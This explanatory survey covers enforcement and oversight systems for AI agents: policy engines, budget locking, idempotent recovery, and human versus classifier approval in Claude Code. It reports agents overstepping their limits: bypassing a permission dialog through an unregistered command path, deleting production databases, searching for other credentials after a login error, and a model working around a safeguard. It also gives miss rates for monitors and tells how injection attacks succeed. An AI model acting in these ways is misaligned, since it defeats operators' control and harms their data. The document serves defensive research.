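Both Sapien and Muruaga's system rely on Schneider's assumption that every relevant action passes through the monitor. This is a large assumption for agents that operate a whole computer, because they can often get the same result by clicking in a window, typing a command, running a script or calling an API.

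Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to grant someone read access to a code repository. The on-screen dialog has a check, but a typed command reaches the same stored settings through an unregistered path. Even when both routes use the same policy, an approval for one may be wrong for the other because the command may have different defaults.

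Their remedy has the operator first list every route to each protected effect, and show that each one passes a check before anything changes. An action then goes through these steps:

1. The system translates the click, command or call into a common description of its effect: who does what, to which resource, for whom.
2. It applies the policy to that description, so equivalent actions get the same answer.
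3. It issues a ticket that is valid for one route, one use and the current state of the system.
4. Just before the change takes effect, it checks the ticket, the action and the state again.
5. It counts the action as done only when the system that made the change returns a matching receipt.

If the agent gets a ticket for the dialog and tries to use it for a typed command, the system cancels the ticket and starts again. The policy also tracks sequences of actions across routes, so an agent can't read a confidential file through one route and send it outside through another.

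Zhu and Wang list 60 routes, covering 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces. They ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two test systems, and an independent checking program accepted the record of every run. When they deliberately damaged the list of routes in 24 ways, the coverage tests caught all 24. These results show that the software follows its specification for the listed routes. The method does not discover routes that the operator has forgotten, and the agent in their example used such a route to get around the dialog. Zhu and Wang are both affiliated with universities and with a company, Accentrust.

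### What the engines stopped, and what they cost

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 short office, banking, travel and chat tasks, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks in realistic software, for which Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own attacks. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. SOPBench tests whether an agent follows a company's written procedures.

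| System and test | Models | Harm or violations, without and with the engine | Tasks completed, without and with | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien, AgentDojo | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | Attacks still possible: 100% by assumption, then 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 | Average task took 66–144 s, up from 12–62 s |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacks still possible: 100% by assumption, then 35% | Within 4% of the agent without a policy | 679 s per task, up from 548 s |
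| Agent-C, τ-bench shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary tasks with a violation: 7%, then none. Harm in 17 hostile tasks: 29%, then none | 77%, then 80%, counting only tasks without a violation | With Qwen3-32B, shop and airline: 480 s, up from 333 s |
| ContrAgent, SOPBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden tasks not blocked: 68%, then 2% | 91%, then 90% | 0.135 s on a task of 1.96 s |
| ContrAgent, AgentDojo recordings | GPT-4o | Successful attacks: 48%, then 11% | 73%, then 72% | 0.16 ms per call |
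| Bounded Agents, AgentDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5 for attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for tasks | Data or money sent out: 75–100%, then none. Manipulation: 91%, then 12% | 9 points fewer with a simulated approver, 14 without | 0.24 ms or less for 99% of checks |
| Cross-interface authorization, own scenarios | No comparable figure | Every recorded run passed the checker | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

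This table is not a sound basis for ranking the systems, because even the three evaluations that use AgentDojo measure different things. Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the agent and can fool every judging model, and they count an attack as possible if the policy would permit any sequence of actions that achieves it. Muruaga inserts one fixed attack call after the agent's first legitimate step. Xiao and colleagues replay old recordings and count an attack as stopped at the first refusal, although a live agent might have tried again. They also took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which an operator would not have.

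Part of Agent-C's apparent gain in completed tasks may come from how Kamath and colleagues define completion. They count a task as completed only if the agent broke no rules, so the unguarded agent loses credit for tasks it finished improperly. The harm scores are more independent because they use lists of malicious actions that the researchers drew up for each hostile task. But there were only 17 hostile tasks, so the 29% figure represents five tasks.

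Comparisons within a study are more useful. On Toolathlon, a simple list of permitted tools for each task left 68% of attacks possible, compared with 35% under Sapien. On AgentDojo, the list left 13–17% possible and Sapien 5–7%. Judging actions by their history helps more on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, as the complaints agent's forbidden email does.

In a test on SOPBench, Xiao and colleagues put the procedures in the agent's prompt instead of enforcing them. The agent blocked 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones, and 18% of those with ten or more constraints. A weaker model given the same prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98% with either model. A second language model that judged every call also blocked 98%, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks.

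Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec on τ-bench, using rules they wrote themselves. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec raised the share of shop tasks without a violation from 38% to 84%, and Agent-C raised it to 100%. On airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C, 39% against 36%. Rules written by a rival team may not be the best ones for AgentSpec, so the gap in violations is weak evidence of what triggered rules could achieve.

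Evaluating a rule takes almost no time. At ten calls a second, checks of 0.24 ms each would take up less than 1% of an agent's time, not counting network delays. Intercepting and logging each call on Toolathlon took 15 to 45 ms. The long delays come from language models. Sapien took an average of 148 seconds to write the policy for a Toolathlon task, and a condition judged by a model added seconds on AgentDojo. An operator who runs the same kind of task every day could write the rules once and avoid most of this delay.

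### Who writes the rules

The engines apply rules reliably, so the remaining errors tend to be in the rules. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that the list of prohibited combinations covers every such outcome. His system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark when it had the full list, but 40% of them succeeded when one pair was missing. The lists contain three to nine pairs for each area of work, plus up to eight longer sequences. A careful operator could review lists this short, but it is harder to know that they are complete.

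Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap in contracts that a language model drafted and people reviewed. When the researchers replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. They attribute nearly all the misses to rules the contracts didn't cover, and very few to misread actions. False alarms were rare, affecting fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

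Translation can also lose part of a rule. The shop's policy in τ-bench allows refunds to an existing gift card, but Agent-C's published formula accepts any payment method whose label contains "gift_card", whether or not the card already belongs to the customer. Another check may catch the difference. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules from the policy document, and the results matched those of the handwritten rules. That is encouraging, but it is a single test with one small agent model.

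Sapien writes new rules for each request, so no human reviews them. Some were too loose, for instance specifying the folder for a new file but not its name. Others were too strict, such as a policy that required the name in the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", when the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". If the request itself is vague, such as "handle my inbox", the policy will be broad too.

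Enforcing more rules is not always better. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs and found that Claude 3.7 never completed a task reliably over four attempts without breaking a rule. Almost all of its successful runs broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Excluding that rule raised its reliable completion rate from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the type of business. If an operator enforced every rule in the policy document, most refusals would be for breaking this minor procedural rule.

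### Actions that nobody foresaw

Sapien refuses any call that its pattern doesn't include, while ContrAgent and Agent-C allow any call that their rules don't mention. An operator therefore has to choose between blocking some harmless calls and allowing some harmful ones. OpenAI's long-running model would probably have made a call outside a Sapien pattern early on its way around the safeguard, but it might never have made a combination of calls that was on a list of prohibited ones.

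Refusing unexpected actions stops the agent from finishing some tasks. On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry, because there is usually another way to continue a long task. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the step the user had asked for, such as changing a payment, and that step had no substitute.

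Neither approach does much to stop a harmful action that resembles the proper one. Of the attacks that remained possible under Sapien, more than 80% depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a report that the user had requested. In Muruaga's InjecAgent tests, 60% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded because they needed only one permitted action, which left a sequence policy with no earlier actions to consider.

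### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike the incident reports, the τ-bench results give violations as a share of a known number of tasks. With no attacker involved, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of shop tasks and 30% of airline tasks, and GPT-5 in 8% and 29%. Many of these violations would be minor in practice, since the rules include steps such as confirming a customer's identity first. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the figures suggest that an operator with strict procedures shouldn't rely on instructions alone, even when nobody is attacking.

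In other respects the benchmarks are easier than real work. Most AgentDojo tasks take three or four turns, and the customers in τ-bench are simulated. Except in 23 attacks that Muruaga designed himself, his attacker makes one attempt and doesn't adapt. He notes that all his benchmarks are synthetic and that he has no data from working deployments. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three authors work, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence than another by the same team.

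The most important difference is in the tools. These engines work best when each tool does one narrow thing, because a call's arguments then show what it will do, whereas a script can hide its effects. Tiffany and colleagues removed Toolathlon's general Python tool for all agents and restricted which commands the agent could type under Sapien. That was reasonable for the experiment, but the agents that deleted databases at PocketOS and SaaStr were coding agents, which normally need to run commands and programs. The evidence is fairly good for the complaints agent, which has only a few narrow tools. An operator of a coding agent would have to replace its general tools with narrow ones or enforce the rules at the systems its programs reach, and these benchmarks give little idea of how much useful work the agent could still do after either change.

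## Experiments with shared limits, last-moment checks and undo

A sequence policy can correctly approve an action and still fail to enforce a limit, because something may change before the action takes effect. Suppose the mail-order company has $100 left in today's refund budget, and two complaints agents each try to refund $60.

1. The enforcement point reads the budget for agent A. Nobody has spent anything, and $60 is less than $100, so it allows the refund.
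2. Before A's refund goes through, the enforcement point reads the budget for agent B. It still finds nothing spent, so it allows this refund too.
3. Both refunds go out, and the company has spent $120.

Both checks were correct at the time. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this problem stale authorization, which means acting on a permission after the facts that justified it have changed. The memory shared across agents that Kaptein and colleagues propose doesn't prevent it by itself, because both checks can read the memory before either refund updates it. The possible overspend grows with the number of agents. If twenty agents check at the same moment, the company could pay out $1,200 from a budget of $100.

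### Taking turns, checking again or reserving

The company can close this gap in several ways. The choice matters most when a refund needs a person's approval, because the gap then lasts as long as the person takes. Suppose a supervisor takes an hour to approve A's refund, and B requests its refund during that hour.

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the budget until A has finished | Pays $60 after an hour | Waits an hour, then gets a refusal | Every agent that needs the budget has to wait |
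| Check the budget again just before paying | Gets a refusal despite the approval | Pays $60 at once | The supervisor's decision is wasted |
| Reserve $60 when A asks | Pays $60 after an hour | Gets an immediate refusal, because only $40 is free | If the supervisor had said no, B would have missed a refund the company could afford |

All three keep spending within $100. A reservation works only if the system checks the balance and deducts the amount in one indivisible step, since otherwise both agents could reserve $60. The system also has to return the reserved amount if the refund never happens.

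### MasuGate and the price of correctness

Peng's prototype, MasuGate, applies these methods to rules that an operator writes separately from the payment software. The system that holds the budget declares which shared figures each rule reads and which each payment changes. MasuGate locks only those figures, evaluates the rule, makes the payment, updates the total and releases the lock, so payments from another team's budget can continue during this time.

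In the main test of correctness, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Simple code that checked the total and then paid let through 79 on average. Cedar, an existing policy engine, let through 81 when the surrounding software supplied the current total with each request. A single lock on the whole system, a hand-written database transaction, and MasuGate with or without reservations all let through exactly 50. Cedar could exceed the budget because in this set-up it could not keep the total fixed until the payment went through.

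Peng measured speed with 32 clients making transfers from 16 separate budgets. When the transfers involved no extra work, MasuGate handled 88.9 a second, about 13% fewer than the single lock. When each transfer needed an extra 10 milliseconds while the budget was locked, the single lock dropped to 52.7 a second because only one transfer could run at a time. MasuGate handled 86.4, or about 64 with reservations. Calls to outside services usually take longer than 10 milliseconds, so a single lock would probably be the slowest choice for most agents.

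Another test ran 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget while a transfer waited one second for approval. Locking the whole system kept the approval valid but stopped all the unrelated transfers until approval came through. Checking again at the end let them proceed, but the competitor spent the money first and the approved transfer failed. When the system reserved the money, the unrelated transfers went through, the competitor was refused immediately, and the approved transfer succeeded. With 64 teams and many approvals pending, however, reservations let only 12% of unrelated transfers finish within the second, because the prototype became a bottleneck.

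Peng also scripted 256 purchases that drew on shared budgets and stock, with no language model involved. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed about 72 purchases on average, 59 of them valid. Another product, Omnigent, completed 108, 66 of them valid. MasuGate completed 71, all valid. The Microsoft toolkit's built-in cost control never let an agent exceed its daily spending limit. Its errors involved team budgets and stock, which it checked before the database changed. These scores depend on how Peng connected the products to the database, so they may not apply to other setups.

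The hand-written transaction was just as correct as MasuGate and about as fast. MasuGate's advantage is that its rules are easier to change. Five typical changes altered 4 lines of trusted payment code with MasuGate, compared with 22 in the hand-written version. An operator with one budget and one stable rule could reasonably write the transaction by hand.

MasuGate's guarantee fails if anyone bypasses it to change the shared figures, for example by editing the budget table directly. It also doesn't extend to most outside services, which cannot take part in the company's database transactions. Peng suggests reserving the money first, calling the service, and then settling the reservation according to the result, but leaves the design for future work.

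### Permits that lapse

An approval may also rest on evidence that the agent is reliable, and that evidence can stop applying. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that numbers each version of an agent's authority and writes the current number on every permit. In the paper's example, an agent gets permission for a trade under version 41 and the order joins a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point refuses it because the permit's number no longer matches the current version. The agent can apply again under version 42.

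The system checks whether evidence still applies, as well as whether it is valid. If the trading agent was tested in calm markets and prices start to swing wildly, the test is still valid but no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. The operator's policy then determines how much authority to withdraw. In the cancelled cloud project that Mukhija and Gupta describe, the cancellation could likewise reduce the agent's authority to buy servers, but somebody would still have to record it where the system could detect it.

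Shajari ran scripted tests on a trading agent with a simulated broker. When the market changed, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. It regained its authority when the market recovered. Changing the dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended. In another test, the enforcement point refused an order with an outdated permit, and the broker received no call.

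These tests show that the program follows its design in one setting. They didn't use a real broker or test the difficult case, in which authority changes between the final check and the broker's acceptance. Shajari acknowledges that a check just before an outside call narrows this gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the system that makes the requested change has to compare the version number in the same indivisible step, and most outside providers would have to alter their software to do that.

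### One approval, one effect

Sometimes an action takes effect but the agent receives no confirmation. Suppose a supervisor approves a $40 refund and the payment company sends the money, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive $80, although nobody approved a second refund.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created this fault in 12 simulated business tasks. Two small open models completed 84% of trials when nothing went wrong. With the fault, they recovered in 47% of the trials they could otherwise complete, averaged over three recovery methods. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of all trials. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did no better when it relied on retrying, recovering in 21% of the trials it could otherwise complete. That method reissued the call after any error, which may be why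 a stronger model didn't help. The researchers caused a fault in every recovery trial, so the figures don't show how often connections drop in practice.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software attaches to a request. If the same label arrives twice, the service returns the first result without acting again. Sah and colleagues found that adding keys helped only in the 3 of 12 tasks where the service recognised them. When they changed all 12 services to recognise keys and left the agents unchanged, two commercial models recovered in 97% of the trials they could otherwise complete, with no duplicates.

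A key doesn't help if the agent reports a failure and a person approves a replacement, because the replacement gets a new key. If the first request was only delayed, both will go through. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, deal with this by treating the original request and any replacement as uses of the same approval:

1. The user approves an exact request, and AID-Guard reserves a single use of that approval.
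2. Just before sending, it checks that nobody has altered the request and that the relevant conditions at the provider still hold.
3. If no answer comes back, it keeps the reservation and asks the provider what happened. It issues no replacement yet.
4. If the provider confirms that the action took effect, the matter is closed.
5. If the action didn't take effect, AID-Guard first gets the provider to block the original request permanently. Only then may it release the approval or allow one replacement.

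Each approval therefore produces at most one effect. If it produces none, AID-Guard holds a certificate based on the provider's own record. It never treats a missing response from the provider as proof that nothing happened.

Tong and colleagues tried this with the test modes of Stripe, a payment company, and with Resend, an email service. All 210 Stripe trials ended as the researchers had specified in advance. In another 40 runs across the two services, they cancelled one request and sent one replacement, with no duplicates. In ten runs, they crashed their own system after Stripe had cancelled a payment but before the system recorded the cancellation. After restarting, the system did not send a replacement until Stripe confirmed the cancellation. They also tried to confirm and cancel the same payment simultaneously in 30 runs, but the cancellation took effect first every time, so those runs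 don't show what happens when the payment goes through first.

AID-Guard is slow in its present form. The median action took 6.8 seconds with it and 2.9 seconds without. Recovering from a lost reply took 10 seconds on average, and certifying that nothing had happened took 14.5. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice the delay, but it would add up for an agent making hundreds of calls.

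The number of completed tasks also fell, from 41 of 48 to 20 with one model and from 42 to 25 with another. Most of the additional failures occurred because the approvals listed exact arguments and the agent used slightly different ones. In a later run, approvals that specified only the type of each value and allowed three uses raised completions from 12 to 22 with the first model and from 17 to 26 with the second. The drop therefore seems to come largely from writing approvals too narrowly, and the handling of lost replies could be useful with broader ones.

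AID-Guard also depends on what the provider offers. If a service can't report a request's final status or permanently block it, the approval remains unresolved until a person investigates. Even with Resend, the protection lasts only 24 hours, because that is how long the service stores its keys.

### Undo, delay and compensation

Stopping an action from happening twice doesn't help when the action was wrong in the first place. The possible remedies then depend on the action.

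True undo restores the earlier state, such as the previous version of a file. Delayed execution holds an action for a time so the operator can cancel it before it has any effect. A compensating action is a new action that offsets the first, as a refund offsets a payment. Compensation is usually incomplete. With a refund, for example, the customer was still without the money for a while, and the bank may keep its fee. A sent email has no real compensating action, because the company can ask the recipient to delete it but cannot make anyone forget it.

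A single task may need all of these. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then sends a confirmation email. The Atomix system lets the agent make the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, sometimes for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. This is safer than falsely reporting success, as Ligatti and colleagues' design does, because the agent has no reason to tell anyone that the email has been sent. If all the bookings succeed, Atomix sends the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

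*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and keeps all outgoing messages in an outbox until the task is finished. It then checks the whole task, including which earlier results influenced each message, and either releases or discards everything. If an agent summarised a log containing a password and drafted a message from the summary, Cordon could trace the message back to the log even if the password no longer appeared word for word.

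This late check can't cover the complaints agent's question to the courier, because the agent needs the answer to finish its task. An operator would have to split the task at that point and check the first part before the email goes out.

### How well recovery works

In the Atomix experiments, GPT-4.1 handled customer-service tasks for a simulated shop while the researchers made 30% of its tool calls fail. With Atomix, it finished 17 of 30 tasks correctly and left no stray effects. With most other recovery methods, it finished between zero and two. But one simpler method, which restores the agent to a saved checkpoint and replays its steps, did about as well as Atomix on this test, with 16.

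Atomix has a clearer advantage with irreversible actions, since restoring the agent's memory doesn't bring back a sent email. In a test of 1,000 emails, it blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released the other 500. Somebody has to label sending as irreversible and supply any check on the content, because Atomix doesn't judge whether an email is appropriate. If they label sending wrongly, the email goes out immediately.

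Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which the steps combined to break a policy. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harmful effect became permanent, while the researchers' own imitations of existing defences stopped 14. Restoring the files took a median of 4 milliseconds. Cordon also passed all 15 checks of whether work could resume correctly, though these covered only five scripted cases. Tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon, not counting any time spent waiting for approval. Once Cordon has released an email, it can only record it and help with compensation.

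Recovery is hardest when a fault strikes halfway through a change. On four of their tasks, Sah and colleagues compared faults at different moments, using two commercial models. The figures give the share of trials in which the agent recovered, counting only those it could complete without a fault:

| When the fault struck | Retry | Retry with keys, where the service recognised them | Check what happened, then retry |
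|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Checking first allowed the agent to recover from only one kind of half-finished task, a software deployment whose status it could look up. In a code repository, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, and in a database some tables existed while others did not. An agent that can inspect the damage also needs a permitted way to repair it. Four simulated tasks are too few to give precise percentages, but the results are reason enough not to rely on an agent to repair its own half-finished work.

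Planning the recovery in advance may work better. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of recovery steps before anyone approves an action, so the approver can see how the operator would reverse it, or that the system found no way to do so. The system checks the steps against the current state without fully simulating the state after the action, so a plan that looks sound could still fail.

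Undoing and repeating part of a task can use less energy than restarting it. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways of continuing after a tool fails, including returning both the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn and repeating it. When the failure came late in a task, this method completed 27 of 30 goals in one version and 29 of 30 in another. The first version used about 20% less energy per completed goal than restarting the task. When the failure came early, the saving was only 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. The method requires tools that can return to their earlier state, which is possible for files and test databases but not for most outside services.

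### What can run first and what needs a check

An action can safely run before review if the operator can fully restore the earlier state, will notice a mistake while restoration is still possible, and can expect nobody outside to act on the result in the meantime. The agent must also be unable to destroy whatever the restoration depends on. PocketOS's deletion would have met the second condition under Railway's later 48-hour delay, but wiping a disk along with its backups fails the first because the operator can't restore the earlier state.

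Applied to the actions discussed so far, these conditions give the following division:

| Action | What can reverse it | What should happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that keeps its old versions | Restoring the old version | An ordinary permission check |
| Delete a database that the host keeps for 48 hours | Restoring it in time | An ordinary permission check, if someone would notice within 48 hours |
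| Read a customer's record | Nothing, but the data stays inside the company | A permission check and an entry in the history, because later rules depend on it |
| Book a hotel | Cancelling, less any fee | Reserving the price from the budget |
| Pay a refund | Another payment, if the customer cooperates | Reserving the amount and attaching an idempotency key |
| Wipe a disk and its backups | Nothing | A check on which disk it is and whether another copy exists |
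| Email someone outside or publish a result | Nothing | A check on the content, the recipient and what the agent has read |

Software can run a check beforehand without involving a person. It can reserve $40 from a budget in milliseconds, so the agent can still pay most refunds at machine speed.

Reversible actions need a limit too, because restoring thousands of files may be hard even when restoring one is easy. At one call every two seconds, an agent could edit 1,800 files in an hour. If employees then work on some of those files, restoring the old versions would also erase their work. The operator could cap the number of changes awaiting review, perhaps at 50, and let the agent continue as a reviewer clears them. If several agents share that cap, each has to reserve a slot before making a change, just as it would reserve money from the refund budget.

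## Experiments and usage data on approval by people and by classifiers

A cap on unreviewed changes protects an operator only if the reviewer examines the changes before approving them. Reviewers may not do this because of approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests with less and less attention after seeing many of them. Evidence on approval fatigue comes from controlled tests and usage records. In a controlled test, researchers know which requests are dangerous, so they can count how many of those a reviewer approves. Usage records cover far more people doing ordinary work, but they seldom show whether a particular approval was right.

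### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before each of these actions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier handles most approvals in place of the user. The classifier is a language model that decides whether to allow or block each proposed action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

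Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

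| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published four of these counts (143, 937, 800 and 6), and the others follow by subtraction. People blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. People blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding the same human review after the classifier would have caught about 5% of what it missed. Reviewers might do better if they saw only a few prompts.

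Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Anthropic also doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see a dangerous command. If people who clicked quickly reached 50 prompts more often, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

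The testers were not risking their own databases, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. A more serious problem is that Anthropic does not report a false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment also does not show whether people notice a forbidden combination of harmless steps, because each tester faced one command that was dangerous by itself.

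### What users do with prompts in ordinary work

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 in 100 requests were safe.

The settings people choose are more revealing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some of them. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent in practice to allowing any command.

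*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a paper rather than a vendor's announcement, covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, while the size of the typical submission stayed the same. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general loosening of standards is an unlikely explanation. The trend doesn't prove that reviewers missed anything, because they would also approve more of an agent's code if they had learned that it was usually sound.

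*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show the name of a script but not the harmful instruction inside it. Even an attentive person would have had trouble recognizing why to refuse those requests. Like other incident reports, these don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

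Researchers still know little about why people approve a particular request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual requests as they arise.

### Whole plans meet more resistance

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. An operator might conclude that people review sequences well when they see the whole sequence at once.

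The figure supports the more modest conclusion that people engage with plans. A plan comes up for approval once instead of fifty times, is written in ordinary language, and is still easy to change. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design or because it leaves out something she wanted, and Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons. Nobody inserted a harmful step into these plans to test whether users would notice. A plan also lists only what the agent intends to do. If the complaints agent's plan read "check the order, ask the courier, tell the sales team", the user could sensibly approve it, and the agent might still copy the customer's record into its email to the courier.

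### When more questions mean less safety

If reviewers tire, each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect and finds that asking a person about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. The study involved no human reviewers, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the calculation.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session. Suppose also that a person blocks 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. An operator who asks about all 200 actions can expect to stop

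2.5 × 0.17 + 7.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.8

of the ten. Another operator uses a filter that sends only 40 actions to the person, including nine of the dangerous ones, and lets the rest run. She can expect to stop 9 × 0.17 ≈ 1.5. The filter lets one dangerous action through unseen and still nearly doubles the number stopped. Neither operator should be happy, since more than eight of the ten dangerous actions go ahead either way.

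### How auto mode decides

Auto mode removes most of the questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the design. Each proposed action goes through up to three stages:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once, as do those covered by narrow rules the user has set. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any command.
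2. Edits to files inside the current project also run without a check, because developers can usually inspect and reverse them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, requests to outside services and the creation of sub-agents. A fast first pass answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.

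The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's current and earlier tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, since those may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent when it finds any.

For the complaints agent, this design would give the classifier the employee's request, the call that read the customer's record and the text of the proposed email, but not the record itself. The classifier could connect the reading with the sending, as a sequence policy does, but couldn't compare the email with the record to find out what had leaked. Like OpenAI's monitor of whole action sequences, the classifier makes a judgement instead of applying a fixed rule.

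Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode should block includes a case in which an agent ran into a login error and, without asking, searched files for other tokens that might work. The classifier is meant to block this because the user may have created those tokens for something else. The events at PocketOS a month later were similar.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Under a sequence policy that counts blocks, control returns to the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, the program stops. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the classifier checks the handover and later reviews the sub-agent's full list of actions before its results come back.

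### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

Anthropic and others have tested the classifier on very different material. A miss is a dangerous action that it allowed.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | Not measured |
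| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, August 2026: commands inserted for 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, 2026: artificial attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The last row comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, for which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with clear aims but unclear limits. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer system where other people have jobs with similar names. A fixed rule for each request determined which jobs the agent could touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authority, and auto mode allowed 115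 of those 142.

The 17% and 81% figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of actions. Ji and colleagues included 93 file edits of a kind that auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those were unsafe. Among the actions the classifier judged, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. To tell them apart, the classifier would have to find out who owned each job, but it doesn't receive the results that would show this. Agent-C, the engine that looked up a customer's original payment method before allowing a refund, had access to that kind of information. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when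 the classifier lacked context about the surroundings.

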